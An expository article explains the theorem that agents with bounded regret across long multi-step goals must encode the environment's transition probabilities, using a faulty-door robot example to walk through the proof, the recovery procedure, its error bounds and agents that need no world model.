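# Must agents that generalise zero-shot to new goals encode a world model? What regret bounds prove

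## The question, the setting and the terms

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an agent's knowledge of which outcomes an action can have in a given situation and how probable each one is. Engineers build some agents to plan with an explicit world model, and train others only to act well, without designing a model into them. Researchers have argued since at least the early 1990s about whether an agent trained only to act could handle a wide range of goals without acquiring a world model. In 2025 four researchers at Google DeepMind formalised the question and proved an answer.

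### The dispute

The case against models comes from robotics. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) reviews the mobile robots of earlier decades: Shakey at SRI, the CART at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse. Each sensed its surroundings, built a two- or three-dimensional model of them and passed the model to a planner, which worked out a path using only the model. The robots were very slow, and most of their computing time went into perception and model-building rather than planning or acting. They also needed surroundings that hardly changed. The CART failed when the sun moved, because the shifting shadows upset its estimate of its own position.

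Brooks and others built robots that reacted directly to the world, with simple circuits and no planner, and found that the robots performed well. Brooks concluded that complete internal models of the world are impossible to obtain and "not at all necessary for agents to act in a competent manner".

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a model that predicts what each action will lead to, and uses it to test plans before acting. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls such a model explicit, since the agent can query it directly to simulate future states. Model-free reinforcement learning omits the predictor and adjusts the agent's behaviour according to results.

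In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether model-free methods can produce a general agent. This matters in practice because accurate models of real environments are very hard to learn, and a model-free approach would avoid that difficulty. The conference poster for the same work, *General agents need world models*, lists formal planning, learning from fewer samples, safety and transfer to new tasks as advantages of explicit models. It lists the computation needed to run the model at decision time and the difficulty of learning it as drawbacks. It also classes three capable robot-control systems, PaLM-E, RT-2 and π0, as model-free.

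Richens and colleagues consider an agent whose chance of success stays above a fixed fraction of the best achievable chance across a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. They prove that an outsider can compute the environment's transition probabilities, to within a known error, from the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). The error shrinks as the agent gets closer to the best achievable performance or can handle goals with more steps. An agent competent only at goals about the next step need not have learned any world model.

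The theorem contradicts Brooks less directly than it may seem to. He argued against complete internal models, and much of the competence he had in mind was routine activity, which he contrasted with problem-solving and planning. He also accepted that an observer may legitimately speak of a robot's beliefs and goals even when the robot manipulates no symbols. The theorem shows that the information is present in the policy, but it does not show whether the agent ever uses it to plan.

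### The environment

The theorem concerns a controlled Markov process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state s and action a, a probability p of moving to each possible next state s'. For each pair of s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. A controlled Markov process is the Markov decision process used in reinforcement learning without its reward function and discount factor, which are left out because the agent will receive its goals separately.

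A small example is enough for most of what follows. A robot can be in a corridor, at a door or in a room, and it has two actions, walk and press. Pressing at the door operates a faulty opener. Three times in ten the robot gets into the room, and otherwise it ends up back in the corridor.

| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | walk | door, with certainty |
| corridor | press | corridor, with certainty (nothing happens) |
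| door | walk | corridor, with certainty |
| door | press | room with chance 0.3, corridor with chance 0.7 |
| room | walk or press | corridor, with certainty |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the robot has failed at the door five times in a row, its sixth press still has a 0.3 chance of succeeding.

Richens and colleagues add some standard conditions. The process must be finite, with finitely many states and actions, and it must offer at least two actions, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to decide. It must be stationary, which means that its transition probabilities never change. It must also be communicating, which means that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

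Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes the last condition with a diagram. An arrow runs from one state to another whenever some action makes that move possible. The process is communicating if an agent could follow the arrows from any state to any other. In the example, arrows run from corridor to door, from door to room and from room back to corridor, so the condition holds. The condition would fail if the door locked behind the robot for good, because no arrow would lead out of the room.

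### What counts as a world model

In the theorem, a world model is an approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error. It has accuracy ε if every entry in the table is guaranteed to be within ε of the true probability. An estimate of 0.35 for the chance of getting through the door, for example, is off by 0.05. A guarantee of ε = 1 is worthless, since any two probabilities lie within 1 of each other.

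Richens and colleagues define a world model by its transition probabilities because they want a model that an agent could plan with. Many researchers also use the term for a representation of the current state, for instance when they find that a neural network trained on a board game encodes the current position of the pieces. But a robot that represents only the fact "I am at the door" cannot work out whether pressing is worthwhile. With the table of transition probabilities it can, and it can also predict beyond the next step, because one-step probabilities chain together. For example, two presses at the door, with a walk back from the corridor after a failure, give the robot a 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51 chance of getting into the room at least once. In a Markov process, the one-step table is enough to predict the course of events under any policy.

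The term "world model" needs a definition because it is now used very loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that no definition is universally accepted, and that a video generator may be called a world model without predicting the effects of actions. Vision researchers may judge a world model by how faithful its images look, and reinforcement learning researchers by whether it improves performance on a task. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that results reported under one definition therefore cannot be compared with results under another.

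*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a compressed model of the physical world's transitions that can handle every perceptual modality. The door robot's small table cannot meet that standard. The theorem's usage is closer to the original definition, which World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) traces to the textbook picture of reinforcement learning. In that picture, an agent acts, the state of the world changes, and new observations inform the next action. Models in this tradition often predict rewards as well as transitions, but the theorem has no rewards, so its model contains only transitions.

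### Goals

Richens and colleagues build goals from basic goals, each of which specifies a set of acceptable states, or state-action pairs, and when the agent must reach one of them: now, next (at the following time step) or eventually (at some time from now on). They write these goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, which engineers commonly use to specify tasks for agents. The agent achieves a goal if the sequence of states and actions it produces makes the statement true.

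For the robot, the simplest goal of interest is "eventually be in the room". The best achievable chance of success is 1, because there is no limit on how many times it can try. The robot walks to the door and presses, and if it fails, it walks back and presses again. After ten presses, the chance that it has never got in is 0.7 to the tenth power, a little under 3 per cent.

Goals can also form sequences, in which the agent must meet each sub-goal before moving on to the next. Take

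⟨eventually press at the door; next be in the room⟩.

This goal resembles the previous one, but the best achievable chance drops to 0.3 because only the first occasion counts for an "eventually" inside a sequence. The robot meets the first sub-goal the first time it presses at the door, and from then on it must meet the second. If it lands in the corridor, the whole goal has failed, even if a later press would work. The best achievable chance therefore equals the transition probability. Without this rule, the robot could keep trying until one press worked, and the best chance would be 1 whether the opener worked three times in ten or three times in a thousand.

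The depth of a sequence, D, is the number of its sub-goals, so this one has depth 2. A goal can also consist of several alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that may either repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest sequence.

The proof depends on one special form of alternative, the either-or goal, whose two branches are incompatible and demand different first actions. Suppose that the robot starts in the corridor. An either-or goal for it is to complete one of these:

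- ⟨now press; eventually press at the door; next be somewhere other than the room⟩
- ⟨now walk; eventually press at the door; next be in the room⟩

The robot's first move is a bet on whether its first press at the door will succeed. If it presses in the corridor, where pressing does nothing, it bets on failure and can win with probability 0.7. If it walks, it bets on success and can win with probability 0.3. Either way it can still reach the door and press, so the first move rules out only the other branch.

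This goal tests the door once. A longer version could require two presses at the door, or fifty, and let the robot bet on how many will succeed. A goal with n such trials has depth D = 2n + 1, because each trial contributes two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the outcome, and the opening move contributes one more. The single-trial goal therefore has depth 3, and a goal with fifty trials has depth 101.

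### Agents and the regret bound

The theorem defines an agent as a goal-conditioned policy, which is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The rule may ignore most of the history. In the original theorem, the agent also sees the full current state and never randomises, but Cifuentes later removes both restrictions. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent learned or what it is made of, so it covers a neural network, a planner with an explicit model and a long list of instructions.

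The policy takes the goal as an input, so it must be ready for any goal in the set. Generalising zero-shot means pursuing a newly stated goal without any practice on it. This is especially demanding when the goal is either-or, because the agent must choose a branch with its first action, before it has learned anything from the current attempt. So it must already have any knowledge of the door that it needs. Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal could be in this position too, if failure might kill it and so rule out a second attempt.

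No realistic agent does as well as possible on everything, and the theorem does not ask for that. It asks for a regret bound. In reinforcement learning, regret usually measures the reward that an agent loses by comparison with the best possible agent. Here the comparison is between chances of success. An agent satisfies the bound δ, a number between 0 and 1, if for every goal in the set

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance.

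Suppose the best possible agent would achieve some goal with probability 0.6, and a particular agent achieves it with probability 0.45. The ratio is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75, so δ = 0.25 on this goal, meaning that the agent's chance of success is a quarter lower than the best possible. Because the bound is a ratio, a goal's difficulty alone does not raise δ. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.03 when the best possible is 0.04 also has δ = 0.25. If a goal is impossible, such as getting into the room directly from the corridor, every agent satisfies the bound on it.

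At δ = 0 the agent is optimal, and at δ = 1 the bound places no constraint on it. The bound must hold for every goal in the set, so an agent that performs perfectly on a thousand goals but has no chance on one more, which a better agent could achieve, satisfies it only at δ = 1. For that reason Richens and colleagues describe an agent by two numbers, δ and the greatest goal depth up to which the bound holds, and assume nothing about how it behaves on deeper goals. They assume only competence, which an experimenter can at least try to measure, and do not require the agent to have consistent preferences or obey any other axiom of rational choice.

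Even a fairly loose bound restricts what the robot may do. Under the either-or goal above, a robot that presses first can achieve the best possible chance of success, 0.7. A robot that walks first has a chance of at most 0.3, about 43 per cent of the best, so its δ on this goal is at least 0.57. A robot that satisfies the bound with δ = 0.25 must therefore press first.

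## How the main proof reads transition probabilities off an agent's choices

The robot in the last example had to press first, and from that move an observer who had never seen the door could work out a limit on p, the chance that a press gets the robot into the room. The robot's bet on failure wins with probability 1 − p, and a bet on success wins with probability p. A robot with δ = 0.25 may bet on failure only if 1 − p is at least 0.75p, so p must be 0.57 or less.

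A bet on a single press gives only a rough limit on p. In the proof of the main theorem, the bet covers many presses, and the observer varies the number of successes that separates its two sides. The number at which the agent switches sides gives an estimate of p.

### The theorem

Take any state s, any action a and any possible next state s', and let p be the probability that a in s leads next to s'. Suppose that an agent satisfies the regret bound δ, with δ below 1, on every goal of depth up to D. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy then determines an estimate p̂ with

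|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((D − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with n trials has depth D = 2n + 1, so D − 1 is 2n and the bound becomes

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) ).

For the faulty door opener, with p = 0.3, the largest error that the theorem allows is as follows.

| Trials n | Depth D | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 50 | 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.205 |
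| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Halving the error takes four times as many trials. The guarantee depends on regret and the number of trials only through the product n(1 − δ), so an agent with δ = 0.5 over 100 trials has the same guarantee as an optimal agent over 50. Even if an agent manages only a tenth of the best achievable chance of success on goals with a thousand trials, its choices reveal the door's transition probability to within 0.05.

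The bound depends on the unknown p, but p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, so the error is at most 1/(2√(n(1 − δ))) for any p. An observer can therefore estimate any transition probability to within 0.05 from the choices of an optimal agent (δ = 0) that can handle 100 trials, and to within 0.01 if the agent can handle 2,500, which means goals of depth 5,001.

Richens and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that an agent can perform better, or achieve more complex goals, only by learning a more accurate model. Suppose a robot acts as if the opener worked 45 per cent of the time, when it really works 30 per cent of the time. If the robot bets on a single press, the mistake does no harm, because failure is more likely at either rate. But if it has to choose between "at most 20 successes" and "more than 20" in fifty presses, it will choose "more than 20", which actually happens about 5 per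 cent of the time. Its δ on that goal is about 0.95. The more trials a goal contains, the smaller the error needed to make the agent choose the wrong side.

### Getting back to the same state

If a goal requires fifty presses at the door, the robot must keep returning to the door. The first lemma proves that in a communicating process, any target state has a policy that reaches it from anywhere with probability 1, so the robot can always return.

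The lemma's policy follows a map of routes to the target. The map first links the target to every state from which some action may lead there directly. It then links those states to the ones from which some action may lead to them, and so on until it includes every state. This gives each state a next state on the way to the target and an action that may lead there, and the policy always takes that action. If the agent lands in a different state, it continues from there, since that state is also on the map.

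Because there are finitely many states, the chance that an attempt reaches the target without a mishap has a minimum q > 0 over all starting states. The chance that m attempts all fail is therefore at most (1 − q)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows. This is trivial when the target is the door, because the robot gets back there from the room in two walks and from the corridor in one. If the target were the room, the full argument would be needed, because each attempt succeeds only three times in ten.

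The lemma implies that travelling between trials doesn't reduce the agent's chance of achieving its goal, because the agent always arrives eventually and the goals have no deadline. The agent's first move doesn't reduce that chance either, so it can serve simply to indicate which side of the bet the agent is taking.

### Why the best chance is binomial

The next goal requires exactly r successes in n trials. The agent must begin with a given action and then complete the trials. In each trial it must eventually take action a in state s, and the trial succeeds if the next state is s' and fails otherwise. The goal language cannot express a count, so the goal has to list every order in which r successes and n − r failures can occur. With ten trials and three successes, there are 120 orders.

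The highest achievable probability of any particular order of successes and failures is pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. By the first lemma, the agent can achieve this probability by making the opening move, then repeatedly going to s and taking a. Each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, because the process is Markov.

The proof also shows that no policy can do better, even by choosing its route back to s carefully. It adds an imaginary action that takes the agent straight to s from any state. This can't lower the best achievable chance, since the agent is free to ignore the action. With the action available, returning to s is instant and certain, so the choice of route no longer matters and the best chance is exactly pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. The best chance in the real environment therefore can't be higher than this. The ordinary policy of walking back to s achieves it, so that policy is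 optimal.

Only one order can occur in a given run, so the chances of the orders add up. Cifuentes, who restates the proof before extending it, explains that the agent can achieve this total because the same policy is best for every order: keep returning to s and taking a. The best chance of exactly r successes is therefore the number of orders times the chance of each. For three successes in ten presses, each of the 120 orders has a chance of about 0.0022, which gives a total of 0.267.

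These are the binomial probabilities, which also describe the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. They don't depend on the other transition probabilities, so the robot's best chance on such a goal would be the same in a maze as in the corridor, as long as it could always find its way back. The original lemma covers only outcomes s' that differ from s. Cifuentes states it for all outcomes, and the argument does not seem to need the restriction, because if a press leaves the robot at the door, it can press again.

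### The bet and what it reveals

Now write X for the number of successes in n trials, and choose a number k between 0 and n. Pick a second action b, different from a. The observer gives the agent this either-or goal:

- take a now, and then have at most k successes in n trials; or
- take b now, and then have more than k successes in n trials.

An agent that opens with *a* gives up the second branch, so it succeeds with probability at most P(X ≤ k). An agent that opens with *b* succeeds with probability at most P(X > k). These two probabilities add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2. An agent that opens with any other action cannot succeed, so the regret bound rules out such an opening for any δ below 1.

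Suppose that the agent opens with a. The regret bound requires its chance of success to be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable, and the best achievable is at least P(X > k), because it could have opened with b. Its actual chance is no more than P(X ≤ k). Hence

if it opens with a: P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X > k).

By the same reasoning,

if it opens with b: P(X > k) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X ≤ k).

Both sides of each inequality depend only on n, k and p. The observer chose n and k, so every answer from the agent restricts the possible values of p.

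At small k the bet on "more than k" is nearly always better, and at k = n the bet on "at most k" cannot lose, so the agent must switch bets somewhere in between. Call k* the smallest k at which it opens with a. An optimal agent switches at the median, the smallest k for which "at most k" is at least as likely as "more than k". The median of a binomial distribution lies within 1 of its mean np, so k*/n is close to p.

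These are the chances for ten presses at the door. The robot starts in the corridor and, as before, presses to bet on few successes and walks to bet on many.

| k | At most k successes | More than k | First move if δ = 0 | First move if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | walk | walk |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | walk | walk |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | walk | either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | press | either |
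| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | press | press |

The optimal robot switches at k* = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10, the true probability. A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse side whenever that side has at least half the chance of the better one. It can do so at k = 2, where 0.383 is 62 per cent of 0.617, and at k = 3, where 0.350 is 54 per cent of 0.650. At k = 1 and k = 4 the worse side has less than a fifth of the chance of the better, so the robot must choose the better side. Its first press can come at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

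Any robot with δ below 0.38 must still choose the better side at every k in the table, so it switches at 3, as the optimal robot does. This includes the robot of the previous section, which has δ = 0.25.

### From the switch to the error bound

In general the observer has two answers to work with: the agent opened with b at k* − 1 and with a at k*. Since P(X > k*) is 1 − P(X ≤ k*), the inequality for a at k* rearranges to

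P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

The inequality for b at k* − 1 concerns "more than k* − 1", which for whole numbers is the same as "at least k*", and it gives

P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

So k* cannot lie far out in either tail of the distribution. For an optimal agent, each tail must have probability at least 1/2, which makes k* a median. The minimum falls to 1/3 for δ = 0.5 and 1/11 for δ = 0.9.

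The last step turns "not far out in the tail" into a distance. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality does this for any random quantity whatever: the chance of landing t or more standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²). Here the mean is np and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). If k* lies t standard deviations above the mean, then the chance of reaching it is at most 1/(1 + t²), and it is also at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Putting the two together,

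1 + t² ≤ (2 − δ)/(1 − δ) = 1 + 1/(1 − δ),

so t is at most 1/√(1 − δ). The same argument, turned round, covers a k* below the mean. Either way

|k* − np| ≤ √( np(1 − p)/(1 − δ) ),

and dividing by n gives the theorem, with k*/n as the estimate.

For ten presses and δ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.45 and t is at most 1.41. The bound therefore puts k* within 2.05 of the mean, 3, and the error within 0.205. Under this bound the switch could be anywhere from 1 to 5, but the two tails leave only 2, 3 and 4, with an error of at most 0.1. The bound is loose because it relies on the Chebyshev inequality, which holds for every distribution and so doesn't use the shape of this one. With a hundred presses, the bound is even looser relative to the largest possible error. A robot with δ = 0.5 must then switch between 28 and 32, so its error is at most 0.02, while the theorem's bound is 0.065.

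For a transition that is certain or impossible, p(1 − p) is zero, so the bound allows no error. This follows from the bets. If the opener never worked, "more than k successes" would be impossible even at k = 0, so any agent with δ below 1 would have to bet against it at once, giving k* = 0 and an estimate of exactly 0. If the opener always worked, the agent would bet on success until k reached n, and the estimate would be exactly 1. Sixteen of the eighteen transition probabilities in the robot's small world are 0 or 1.

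An observer who finds k* = 0 cannot conclude that the transition is impossible. With ten trials, an optimal agent switches at k = 0 whenever p is below about 0.067, because ten failures in a row are then more likely than not. The procedure records all such probabilities as 0. Even with an optimal agent, it records a probability of one in a hundred as 0 until goals contain about 69 trials. The absolute error is small throughout, as the theorem guarantees, but a planner that used the recovered table would treat a rare accident as impossible.

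### Agents that are nearly optimal

At δ = 0, the theorem's error bound is looser than necessary. An optimal agent switches at the median, which is within 1 of np, so the error is at most 1/n. For a hundred presses, this bound is 0.01, while the general formula gives 0.046.

A second calculation in the proof captures this for small δ and large n. It replaces the Chebyshev inequality with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the binomial distribution can stray from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation. For small δ the threshold (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) is roughly 1/2 − δ/4, so k* can miss the middle of the curve by a probability of only about δ/4. Near its middle the cumulative bell curve is almost a straight line, and a probability of δ/4 corresponds to about 0.63δ standard deviations. Converted into an error in p, this is about

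0.63 δ √( p(1 − p)/n ), plus a constant divided by n.

The error is of order δ/√n + 1/n. The second term arises because k* must be a whole number and the bell curve only approximates the binomial distribution. When δ is smaller than about 1/√n, this term dominates, and extra trials reduce the error much faster than the general bound implies. With a hundred presses and δ = 0.1, the first term is only 0.003. In that case the robot must switch at exactly 30 and the estimate is exactly right, while the general bound allows an error of 0.048.

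The approximation needs np(1 − p) to be large, so it fails for rare outcomes. This value is 21 for a hundred presses at the door, but only about 1 for a thousand trials of an outcome with probability 0.001, so only the general bound applies to that outcome.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer the agent a choice between "exactly r successes" and "exactly r + 1", and reach an error of order 1/n + δ for δ below one half. They present this as an improvement on the general bound's 1/√n, which it is for short goals and small δ, but the δ term does not shrink as goals get longer. At the door with δ = 0.1, their formula gives 0.032 for a hundred trials, compared with 0.048 from the general bound. For a thousand trials, it gives 0.027, compared with 0.015.

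### The recovery procedure

The proof is constructive: following it step by step produces the estimate. To recover one transition probability, an observer does the following.

1. Choose the state s, the action a and the outcome s' to test, a number of trials n, and a second action b.
2. Set k to 0.
3. Give the agent the either-or goal "a now, then at most k successes in n trials, or b now, then more than k", and note its first action.
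4. If the agent chooses b, raise k by 1 and return to step 3. If it chooses a, stop and call this value k*. If it still chooses b at k = n − 1, set k* to n, because at k = n its answer is forced.
5. Take k*/n as the estimate of p.

Repeating this for every combination of s, a and s' gives the whole table of transition probabilities. The agent never has to carry out any of the plans, because the observer needs only the first action that the policy returns for each goal. The observer can ask every question with the robot standing in the corridor, even those about what happens in the room. The observer can compute the estimate without knowing δ, but needs δ to bound its error.

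Richens and colleagues call the algorithm unsupervised because it takes no data from the environment and no examples of correct answers, and universal because the same steps work for every agent and environment that satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They also compare it with two older problems, planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning produces a policy from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a model and a policy. The algorithm produces the model from a policy and goals.

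The published pseudocode differs slightly from the proof, in that it starts at k = 1 rather than 0 and returns (k* − ½)/n rather than k*/n. The half comes from the calculation for small δ, which places np midway between k* − 1 and k*. This shift is at most 1/(2n), which is negligible for large n but matters for ten presses. The optimal robot switches at 3, so the pseudocode returns 0.25, even though an optimal robot switches at 3 only if p lies between about 0.259 and 0.355. The pseudocode also returns 0.05 for an impossible transition and 0.95 for a certain one, so only the proof's version recovers such transitions exactly.

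The procedure estimates each probability separately, so the estimates for one state and action need not add up to 1. An optimal robot's choices over ten presses give 0.3 for landing in the room and 0.7 for landing in the corridor. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch at 4 for the room and at 8 for the corridor, giving 0.4 and 0.8. Each estimate is within the theorem's bound, but an observer would have to rescale them before using the table to plan.

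### How many questions it takes

An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. Estimating each one takes at most n questions, so with n = 100, estimating all of them takes at most 200,000 questions.

A binary search needs far fewer questions. The observer starts with k in the middle of the range, moves to the upper half if the agent bets on more than k and to the lower half if it bets on at most k, and repeats this until one value is left. This takes about log₂ n questions per transition, or seven for n = 100, and 14,000 for the whole table. The error bound holds even if the agent changes sides several times as k rises, as a robot with δ = 0.5 may do between 2 and 4. The bound needs only two neighbouring values of k, with a bet on "more" at the lower and on "at most" at the upper, and a binary search always ends at such a pair.

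Counting up from zero also usually takes fewer questions than its maximum, because the observer stops when the agent's choice switches. For a given state and action, the probabilities of the 20 outcomes add up to 1, so for a nearly optimal agent the 20 switching points add up to roughly n. With n = 100, that makes about 120 questions for all 20 outcomes and about 12,000 for the whole table, slightly fewer than with binary search. At n = 1,000, binary search needs far fewer questions.

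The length of each question is a more serious obstacle. A person can say "at most three of ten presses succeed" in a few words, but in the goal language every order of successes and failures must be listed separately. The two branches together cover all the orders, so a goal with ten trials has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 alternatives. At k = 3, 176 of them belong to the first branch and 848 to the second. With a hundred trials, the number of alternatives has 31 digits, far too many to write out for an agent that reads goals in this form. Cifuentes measures this length by a goal's width, the number of alternatives in it, and shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough.

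## What each assumption does, and agents that need no world model

The theorem rests on assumptions about the agent's goals, the depth of those goals, the agent's regret and its environment. We can see what each assumption contributes by dropping it and looking for an agent that meets the others but encodes little or nothing about the transition probabilities.

### A random walker that always succeeds

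A robot could ignore its goal and toss a coin at every step to decide whether to walk or press. It would need 20 steps on average to get from the corridor into the room, compared with about seven for a robot that goes straight to the door and keeps pressing. But the argument of the first lemma also covers agents that act at random, so in a finite communicating process the coin-tossing robot still reaches any given state with probability 1. For the same reason, it takes every action in every state infinitely often.

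The random walker therefore achieves, with probability 1, any achievable goal made only of "eventually" steps, such as

⟨eventually be in the room; eventually press in the corridor; eventually be in the room⟩.

The agent's δ is 0 on all such goals, at any depth. But the agent would toss the same coin if the opener worked once in a million presses, so nobody could work out p from its behaviour.

The original theorem covers only agents that never randomise, but a deterministic robot can do just as well. In each state, it alternates between walking and pressing, starting with walking. There are finitely many states, so it must keep returning to at least one. It keeps taking both actions there, so it keeps reaching every state that either action can lead to. The same is true of those states, and since every state can be reached from every other, the robot keeps reaching all of them. It has to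 remember which action it last took in each state, but it doesn't predict anything.

Neither robot would do well under a deadline. If the robot has only two steps to get from the corridor into the room, the best achievable chance of success is 0.3 and the random walker's is 0.075, which gives the random walker a δ of 0.75. To do well, a robot needs to know which action leads towards the room. It still doesn't need to know p, because "walk, then press" is the best plan whether the opener works 30% or 90% of the time.

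Including a "next" step in a goal isn't enough to force a model either. The best any agent can do on ⟨eventually press at the door; next be in the room⟩ is succeed with probability 0.3, and the random walker matches this because its first press at the door works as often as any other agent's. Cifuentes uses the same fact to show that an agent can be optimal on the goals in the main proof by making the right opening move, the only one that requires any knowledge of p, and then acting at random.

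### Betting before exploring

If an either-or goal had no opening move, any robot that pressed the door ten times would achieve it, because the robot would succeed either at most three times or more than three. The goal is a bet only because the robot's opening move rules out one of the branches, and the robot has to make that move before it first presses the door.

Suppose instead that the robot could test the door as often as it liked before betting, and that only presses after the bet counted. A robot that knew nothing about the door could press it a thousand times, count the successes and bet accordingly. If p = 0.3, its estimate would typically be off by about 0.015. With no deadline, it could keep testing until the estimate was good enough for a bet of any given length, bringing its δ as close to 0 as required.

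The instructions "test, count, then bet" would work at any door, so a policy consisting of them contains no information about this one. An observer would see the same first action from the robot for every k. The robot learns a model of the door during the attempt, but that model is in its history rather than in the policy it started with.

This leaves room for a version of Brooks's view, which Richens and colleagues summarise as saying that the world is its own best model. An agent that can observe the world before committing can consult it directly. They accept that some learning during the task will be necessary where learning the dynamics in advance is infeasible, and note that the speed of interaction with the environment limits such learning. Their theorem concerns what an agent must know beforehand, and the amount depends on how early its tasks force it to commit.

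### Agents that look one step ahead

The error bound has D − 1 in its denominator, so it gives no guarantee for goals of depth 1. Agents competent only at such goals may need no model, or they may have one that the proof doesn't reveal. Richens and colleagues settle which is true with a second theorem.

The theorem concerns myopic agents, whose goals each require them to be in one of a specified set of states at the next step. To be optimal on all such goals, an agent needs only a list of the best action for each state and each set. For the robot at the door, the list includes "to be in the room, press" and "to be in the corridor, walk". Under the theorem, nobody can derive from an optimal myopic policy a bound on any transition probability tighter than ε = 1, which every estimate satisfies because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

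The proof constructs an environment in which every action has the same effects. At the door, for example, walking and pressing would have the same chance of leading into the room. Every action is then equally good for every myopic goal, so an agent with any list is optimal. The robot's list would be the same whether the chance of entering the room was 0.02 or 0.98. An observer who has only the list cannot exclude this environment, and so cannot exclude any value of p.

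The proof relies on exact ties between actions, which are exceptional. For agents that maximise a discounted reward, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that environments with more than one optimal policy have measure zero, so an environment drawn at random almost certainly has just one. But the conclusion of the second theorem doesn't depend on ties. In a modified environment, the robot's action has no effect at the door 99 times in a hundred, and in those cases the robot enters the room with chance 0.9. The rest of the time, the door behaves as usual. Pressing then leads into the room with chance 0.894 and walking with chance 0.891. Pressing is still strictly better, and the same mixture preserves the ranking of actions for every other state and every other set of outcomes. The best myopic policy is therefore unchanged, although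 p has risen from 0.3 to 0.894.

A myopic policy can still contain a great deal of information about which action is best. An environment with 20 states has over a million sets of states, and the policy gives the best action in every state for each set. An observer who sees the robot choose to press learns that pressing is at least as likely as walking to lead into the room. But every such choice compares two actions by their chance of reaching the same outcomes, and the likelier action may still be very unlikely to work. The either-or goals instead compare two outcomes of the same action. Because the chances of those outcomes must add up to 1, even a single trial, at depth 3, shows whether p is above or below one half.

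Planning far ahead for a single purpose does not require a full model either. The same work on reward maximisers proves that an optimal deterministic policy for one reward function contains log₂ m bits of information about the environment for each state, where m is the number of actions. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The door robot's policy therefore contains 3 bits. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy contains about 46 bits, while the table of transition probabilities has 1,900 independent entries. An observer needs the agent's choices under many different goals to determine the whole table.

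### How much failure the theorem tolerates

The regret bound connects the agent's choices to the real door. If a robot wrongly believed that p was 0.7, the recovery procedure would return about 0.7, which describes the robot's belief rather than the door. The bound excludes such a robot because its mistake leads it to make losing bets. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent fails its regret bound on a set of goals, the same policy would satisfy the bound in another environment, where at least one transition probability differs from the true one. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore can't tell whether it is failing in the true environment or succeeding in the other one.

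A very loose regret bound is enough if the goals are long. The theorem's bound on the error is widest at p = 0.5, where guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 requires n(1 − δ) to be at least 100.

| Regret bound δ | Trials n | Depth D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 201 |
| 0.1 | 112 | 225 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 401 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2,001 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 20,001 |

An agent with only a tenth of the best achievable chance must still have an accurate model, because long bets are usually lopsided. In a thousand presses at p = 0.5, the number of successes is nearly always within 50 of 500. A robot that took p to be 0.56 would bet on "more than 550", which happens about seven times in ten thousand, far less than a tenth of the best chance. With δ = 0.9, the robot can choose the worse side only when that side has at least a tenth of the better side's chance, so it must switch sides somewhere between 479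 and 521. Its error is then at most 0.021, less than half the theorem's bound.

So if such a robot fails nine times in ten on a lopsided bet, it must be failing after the opening move, for instance because it breaks down on the way back to the door. This argument holds only if the robot's choices are deterministic. A robot that chose its opening move by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of success on every bet, so it would satisfy δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about the door.

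Allowing δ = 0.9 is also less lenient than it looks, because shortfalls compound along a sequence. A robot that knows p exactly but breaks down for good at one press in 400 has only an 8 per cent chance of completing a thousand presses, so it violates the bound even at δ = 0.9. Lu and colleagues prove that, for any δ below 1, every non-optimal deterministic policy that chooses actions using only the goal and the current state violates the bound at some depth.

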